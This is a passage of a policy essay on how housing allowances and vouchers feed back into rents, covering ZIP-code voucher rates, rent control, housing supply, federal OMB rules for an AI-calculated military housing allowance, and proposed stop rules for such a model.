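HUD calculates a voucher rate for a ZIP code by multiplying the metropolitan rate by the ratio of the ZIP code's median rent to the metropolitan median. This shifts money between neighbourhoods but does little to weaken the loop. In a ZIP code where voucher holders rent 15 per cent of homes and pass-through is 41 cents per dollar, k would be about 0.06, compared with less than 0.01 for a typical city.

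ZIP-code rates can still save money by lowering ceilings that were too generous for cheap areas. Park found that federal spending per voucher fell overall in the areas that switched, mainly where rents differed less between neighbourhoods. In Dallas, where the early savings had paid for moves to better neighbourhoods, spending later rose substantially. Between 2017 and 2022, the share of Dallas voucher households in expensive areas grew from 29 to 43 per cent. Those moves were the purpose of the reform, so the extra spending isn't a sign that the loop strengthened.

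Checking that each rent is reasonable directly reduces pass-through. Halving pass-through would cut k from 0.6 to 0.3 and the displacement from $125 to $71. An anchor with half the weight would achieve the same reduction, but with rent checks, real increases in local rents would still reach the rate.

Rents in current leases nearby may already reflect the payment, so an agency could compare the proposed rent with rents in leases signed before the last rate rise, after adjusting the older rents for rent growth in places the programme barely affects. If this rule were too strict, landlords would turn recipients away.

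Tenants can sometimes do the checking themselves. Britain's Renters' Rights Act, which took effect in May 2026, gave them stronger powers to challenge excessive rent increases, according to Franklin and Timms. Claimants with rents above the rate have the most reason to use these powers.

### Rent control and new homes

McCulloch and Elliott (2026), in *How rent controls reduce the cost of Local Housing Allowance uprating*, propose limiting rents directly. In this briefing for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation (JRF), an anti-poverty charity, they call for returning the allowance to the 30th percentile every year and linking rent increases to inflation, both during and between tenancies. They cite the precedent of social housing, where the government already caps rent increases at inflation plus one percentage point.

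JRF estimates that restoring the link would cost £1.7 billion in 2027/28. Scottish Housing News' *JRF* puts the yearly cost by 2030/31 at £2.7 billion without rent control and £1.6 billion with it, a saving of about 40 per cent. JRF also expects low-income renters outside the benefits system to be 10 per cent better off that year.

The saving would come from slowing the rise in all rents, whatever its cause. It would exist even if the allowance had no effect on the market, so it doesn't measure the loop. Strict rent control would weaken the loop, because landlords could not raise rents above the limit when the allowance rose. But controlled rents would also be a poorer guide to whether a family could find a home. The rate might cover the rent on three homes in ten while few of those homes were available.

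IPPR's *‘Double lock’ rent cap would ease pressure* describes another version, which would limit yearly increases to inflation or wage growth, whichever was lower. IPPR estimates that such a cap, starting in 2020, would leave rents about 7 per cent lower at the end of the decade than they would otherwise be.

Opponents of rent controls expect landlords to sell. *Charity urges balanced rent controls to tackle rising rents*, on the landlord website Property118, cites the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, which argues that controls may help existing tenants at first but usually raise rents in uncontrolled homes and reduce the supply and quality of housing. The article also mentions an 11.6 per cent rent increase in Scotland, which critics blame on the rent cap there. Rents also rose in places without a cap, so that figure alone doesn't show the cap's effect.

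In *How tax reform would make rent controls feasible to deliver*, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation accepts that some landlords with mortgages would be in difficulty. It would restore their tax relief on mortgage interest and pay for it by charging National Insurance, a payroll-style tax, on rental income. Its modelling shows fewer landlords losing money by 2030 with rent control and these tax changes than under current taxes with no rent control. This answers part of the objection, but a landlord who is making a profit might still sell if another investment paid better.

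Building more homes reduces pass-through without holding down the payment or the rent. Under the earlier formula for a subsidy to every tenant, with a demand elasticity of 0.5, raising the supply elasticity from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the landlords' share from 83 to 50 cents per dollar. But this would take a long time. The Week in Housing's *Making rent controls work* cites an official forecast that British rents will keep rising in line with wages until at least the end of the decade, even if the government meets its target of 1.5 million homes. The extra £1.5 billion that Timms mentions would provide around 10,000 homes in England, or roughly one for every 190 households across Britain that rely on the allowance.

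### What federal AI rules would require

The United States already has rules that would probably apply to a housing allowance calculated with AI. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Russell Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), instructed federal departments on how to use and test AI. OMB oversees federal agencies for the president. The memo replaced one from the Biden administration. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both to the same decade of advocacy by researchers, companies and campaigners. A White House list of OMB memos through late June 2026 shows no replacement for Vought's memo, and agencies were still using its categories in August.

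Vought's instructions cover the military, except for AI in national security systems, and a housing allowance calculation is unlikely to fall under that exception. In 2024 the CDAO, the Defense Department's chief AI officer, planned to follow the earlier memo's risk rules and issued no waivers. Vought's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, such as the department's current interpolation between types of home. The definition sets no minimum complexity, so a simple model that learned its weights from rents could count as AI.

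The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, a person's access to housing. Vought presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency relies on it to determine pay in federal employment. A model that set the housing allowance would fit these descriptions fairly well, though military service might not count as federal employment in this sense.

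The words "principal basis" create a larger loophole. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office generally does not consider AI output the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the output. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still avoid the safeguards.

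That guidance concerns hiring, but the Defense Department could reason the same way, since its staff already review and smooth the rates. Human review would be a weak safeguard, because the rents in local leases would seem to confirm a rate even where the payment had raised them. Vought also allows an agency to classify a system as high-impact when a human oversees the decision.

The table's left column lists Vought's main requirements for high-impact AI. The memo doesn't mention feedback loops, so the right column suggests how to apply each one to a housing rate.

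| Requirement | Application to a housing rate |
|---|---|
| Test the system before use in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes | Predict rents after landlords respond, as well as matching past leases |
| Assess its impact and costs, with a review by someone who did not develop it | Report a range for k and the likely cost to the budget and other tenants |
| Monitor it for unforeseen problems and changes in its data or context | Estimate k again after each round of rate changes |
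| Offer human review and appeals where appropriate | Review rates that may be too high as well as those that may be too low |
| Provide a fail-safe where practicable | Decide in advance what to pay if the model has to stop |

An agency could meet the wording of these requirements using only the accuracy checks that miss the feedback loop between the rate and market prices. If a company refused to share its model, Vought would let the agency test it by submitting data and checking the outputs. These tests would show what rates the model produces, but not how landlords would respond to them.

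Nobody will be paid the rates proposed in the section 624 study, so they would hardly be the basis for any decision. A later trial that paid them might also be exempt from the minimum requirements, because Vought exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The agency should let people opt out where possible and apply the safeguards where practicable. The exemption could apply just when landlords could first respond to AI-calculated rates.

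The Defense Department must publish summaries of any waivers and of any decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, but it doesn't have to list its individual AI systems in the public inventory that most other agencies publish. The memo gives the public no enforceable rights, so a service member could not rely on it in court.

### Who should do what

Officials should set the housing standard, as CNA recommends, and a separate team should estimate the rents. This keeps anyone from improving a model's score by redefining which homes are adequate. Someone who reports to neither group should estimate k, because a high k would embarrass both.

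People who supply rent data should not profit from the rate it helps set. The companies that run privatised military housing can profit this way, so the department could leave out their rents and still use what they know about an area, after confirming it with other sources.

Section 624 bars companies for past price-fixing, but a company with a clean record might still earn most of its income from landlords. The text on AGORA also allows a "combination of entities" to carry out the study and doesn't specify whether one excluded member would disqualify the group. The department could use the contract to close both gaps by requiring every member and major data supplier to disclose its landlord clients.

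The contract should also protect unpublished rates, because an early look at next year's allowance would be valuable to anyone selling rent-setting software. Vought advises agencies to stop suppliers from using government data to improve their commercial products without permission, and to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. According to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*, a companion memo requires agencies that buy AI to consult experts in law, technology, procurement, privacy and civil liberties. For a housing rate, agencies would also need to consult someone who understands rental markets.

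Publishing the method would help outsiders find errors, but it could also help landlords influence the survey. The company in the earlier example, which moved a median by raising four asking rents, could do this more easily if it knew which homes the department would sample. The department could publish its formula, and later the unsmoothed medians, while choosing homes at random and keeping their addresses secret. Section 624 requires it to publish only its methodology and the types of data it uses, so the law would allow it to keep the addresses secret.

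CNA suggests that a simpler method based on public indices could earn more trust if the department said openly that it might depart from the method in unusual cases. A record of each departure would let researchers check whether officials raised rates more often than they lowered them.

Appeals can create a bias of this kind. Suppose half of all rates are $100 too high and half are $100 too low. If recipients win appeals against half of the low rates and nobody challenges the high ones, the average rate becomes $25 too high. With a k of 0.6, a persistent error of that size would grow to about $63 and then level off. An agency can prevent this by also resurveying a random sample of areas each year and correcting errors in both directions.

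### When to stop

Vought requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum requirements, but sets no limit on feedback. An agency could set its own limit before it pays the first rate, when nobody yet has a result to defend. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Upper estimate of k | Possible displacement from a $50 standing error | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Less than $63 | Continue, and estimate k again after the next rate change |
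| 0.2 to 0.5 | $63 to $100 | Tighten rent checks and test an outside anchor |
| Above 0.5 | More than $100 | Stop using the model's rates and switch to the fallback |

The rule uses the upper end of the margin of error because a small trial can easily miss a strong loop. In the earlier 15-area example, the upper limit was 0.35, so the agency would have to take precautions even though the loop might be harmless. This gives the agency a reason to pay for a better estimate.

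If the agency stops the model, it still has to pay a rate. It could use the last rate that passed an independent check, raised each year in line with rents in places the programme barely affects. If local rents grew one percentage point a year faster than rents in those places, a $1,500 rate would fall only about $15 behind in the first year, but the gap would widen every year after that. The agency should set a deadline for repairing or replacing the model, and keep surveying local rents until then to track how far the fallback rate has drifted from them.
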